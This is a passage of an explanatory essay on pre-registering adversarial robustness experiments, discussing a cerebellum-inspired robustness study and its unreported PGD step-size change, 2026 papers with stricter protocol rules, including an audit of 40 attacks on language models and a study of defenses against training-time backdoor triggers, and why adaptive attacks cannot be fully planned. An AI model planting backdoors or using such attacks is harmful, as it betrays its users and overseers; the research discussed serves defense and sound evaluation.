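*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) distinguishes pre-registration, which requires only that a third party time-stamp the plan, from registered reports, which also require reviewers to accept the plan before the experiments. Registered reports are harder to arrange because someone has to find qualified reviewers. A NeurIPS workshop tried registered reports for machine learning in 2020, and one of them concerned adversarial robustness.

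In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in Simulated Cerebellum*, Liu, Li and Chen (2020) asked whether three features of the cerebellum, a part of the brain, make a network more robust. They fixed the datasets, two attacks and two perturbation sizes per dataset in advance. None of the features helped significantly, and they published the negative result.

When they trained and attacked the model one image at a time instead of 50, its accuracy under PGD on handwritten digits at ε = 0.1 rose from 55.8% to 95.2%. They could have made this a headline result, but it was outside the plan, so they put it in an appendix and suggested that badly chosen attack settings might be responsible. Their results support that suspicion, since accuracy was lower under the single-step attack FGSM, at 89.0%, and PGD should have been the stronger attack.

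The published plan also lets readers check the final report. Liu and colleagues list three changes from the plan: larger batches, wider networks and no checks for misleading gradients. They skipped those checks because they had found no considerable improvement, which is reasonable, since a successful attack needs no further proof. But the step size for PGD is 0.01 in the plan and 0.1 in the final settings, and they don't list that change. The difference may be a misprint. If not, each step on CIFAR-10 was more than three times the largest allowed perturbation, which could have weakened the attack.

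Several papers from 2026 have stricter rules for changes:

- *MechAudit-40* (2026), an audit of 40 ways to attack language models, requires researchers to fix the attacks, their budgets, the stopping rules and the judge's instructions before the reported analyses. A later correction needs a new version of the protocol and invalidates the final runs it affects.
- *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) uses software that refuses to start an experiment unless the protocol file exactly matches the committed copy. When one part of the experiment failed on its fifth attempt, the paper recorded it as missing data.
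- *Patching the Protocol* (2026) allows changes, but each must carry a date, leave the earlier text intact and state its effect on data already collected.

A team can also register part of a study after seeing some results. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) tested defenses against backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker plants during training. They already knew the results under the benchmark's standard training schedules, so they registered only the runs with swapped schedules, and reported the predictions that failed. They hosted the dated file themselves, which is weaker evidence than a third party's time stamp.

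### Why the adaptive attack stays outside

Nobody can list every setting of an adaptive attack in advance, because the attacker learns from each failure. Tramèr and colleagues read each paper for possible weaknesses, built a loss function to exploit them, ran the attack and revised it based on the results. A plan that allowed only the first version would have ruled out those revisions.

Developers may also tune a defense, perhaps without meaning to, until it resists the particular attacks in a fixed grid. RobustBench accepts adaptive evaluations partly for this reason. Croce and colleagues also built a warning into AutoAttack for results that look unreliable. When it appears, the RobustBench organizers run adaptive attacks themselves and encourage others to do so.

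A verified successful attack on a deterministic classifier is equally strong evidence whether or not it was planned, although in most sciences an unplanned analysis is weaker evidence than a planned one. A failed attack deserves more suspicion if it was unplanned, because the attacker may have stopped too soon.

The team behind model D can still settle some details of the adaptive attack in advance. It can name the attacker, preferably someone outside the team, set a minimum time for the attack, and promise to publish every attempt. Tramèr and colleagues reported on every defense they had initially selected and described their steps in the order they took them. With a record like that, a reader can see which weaknesses the attacker looked for and start by looking for others.
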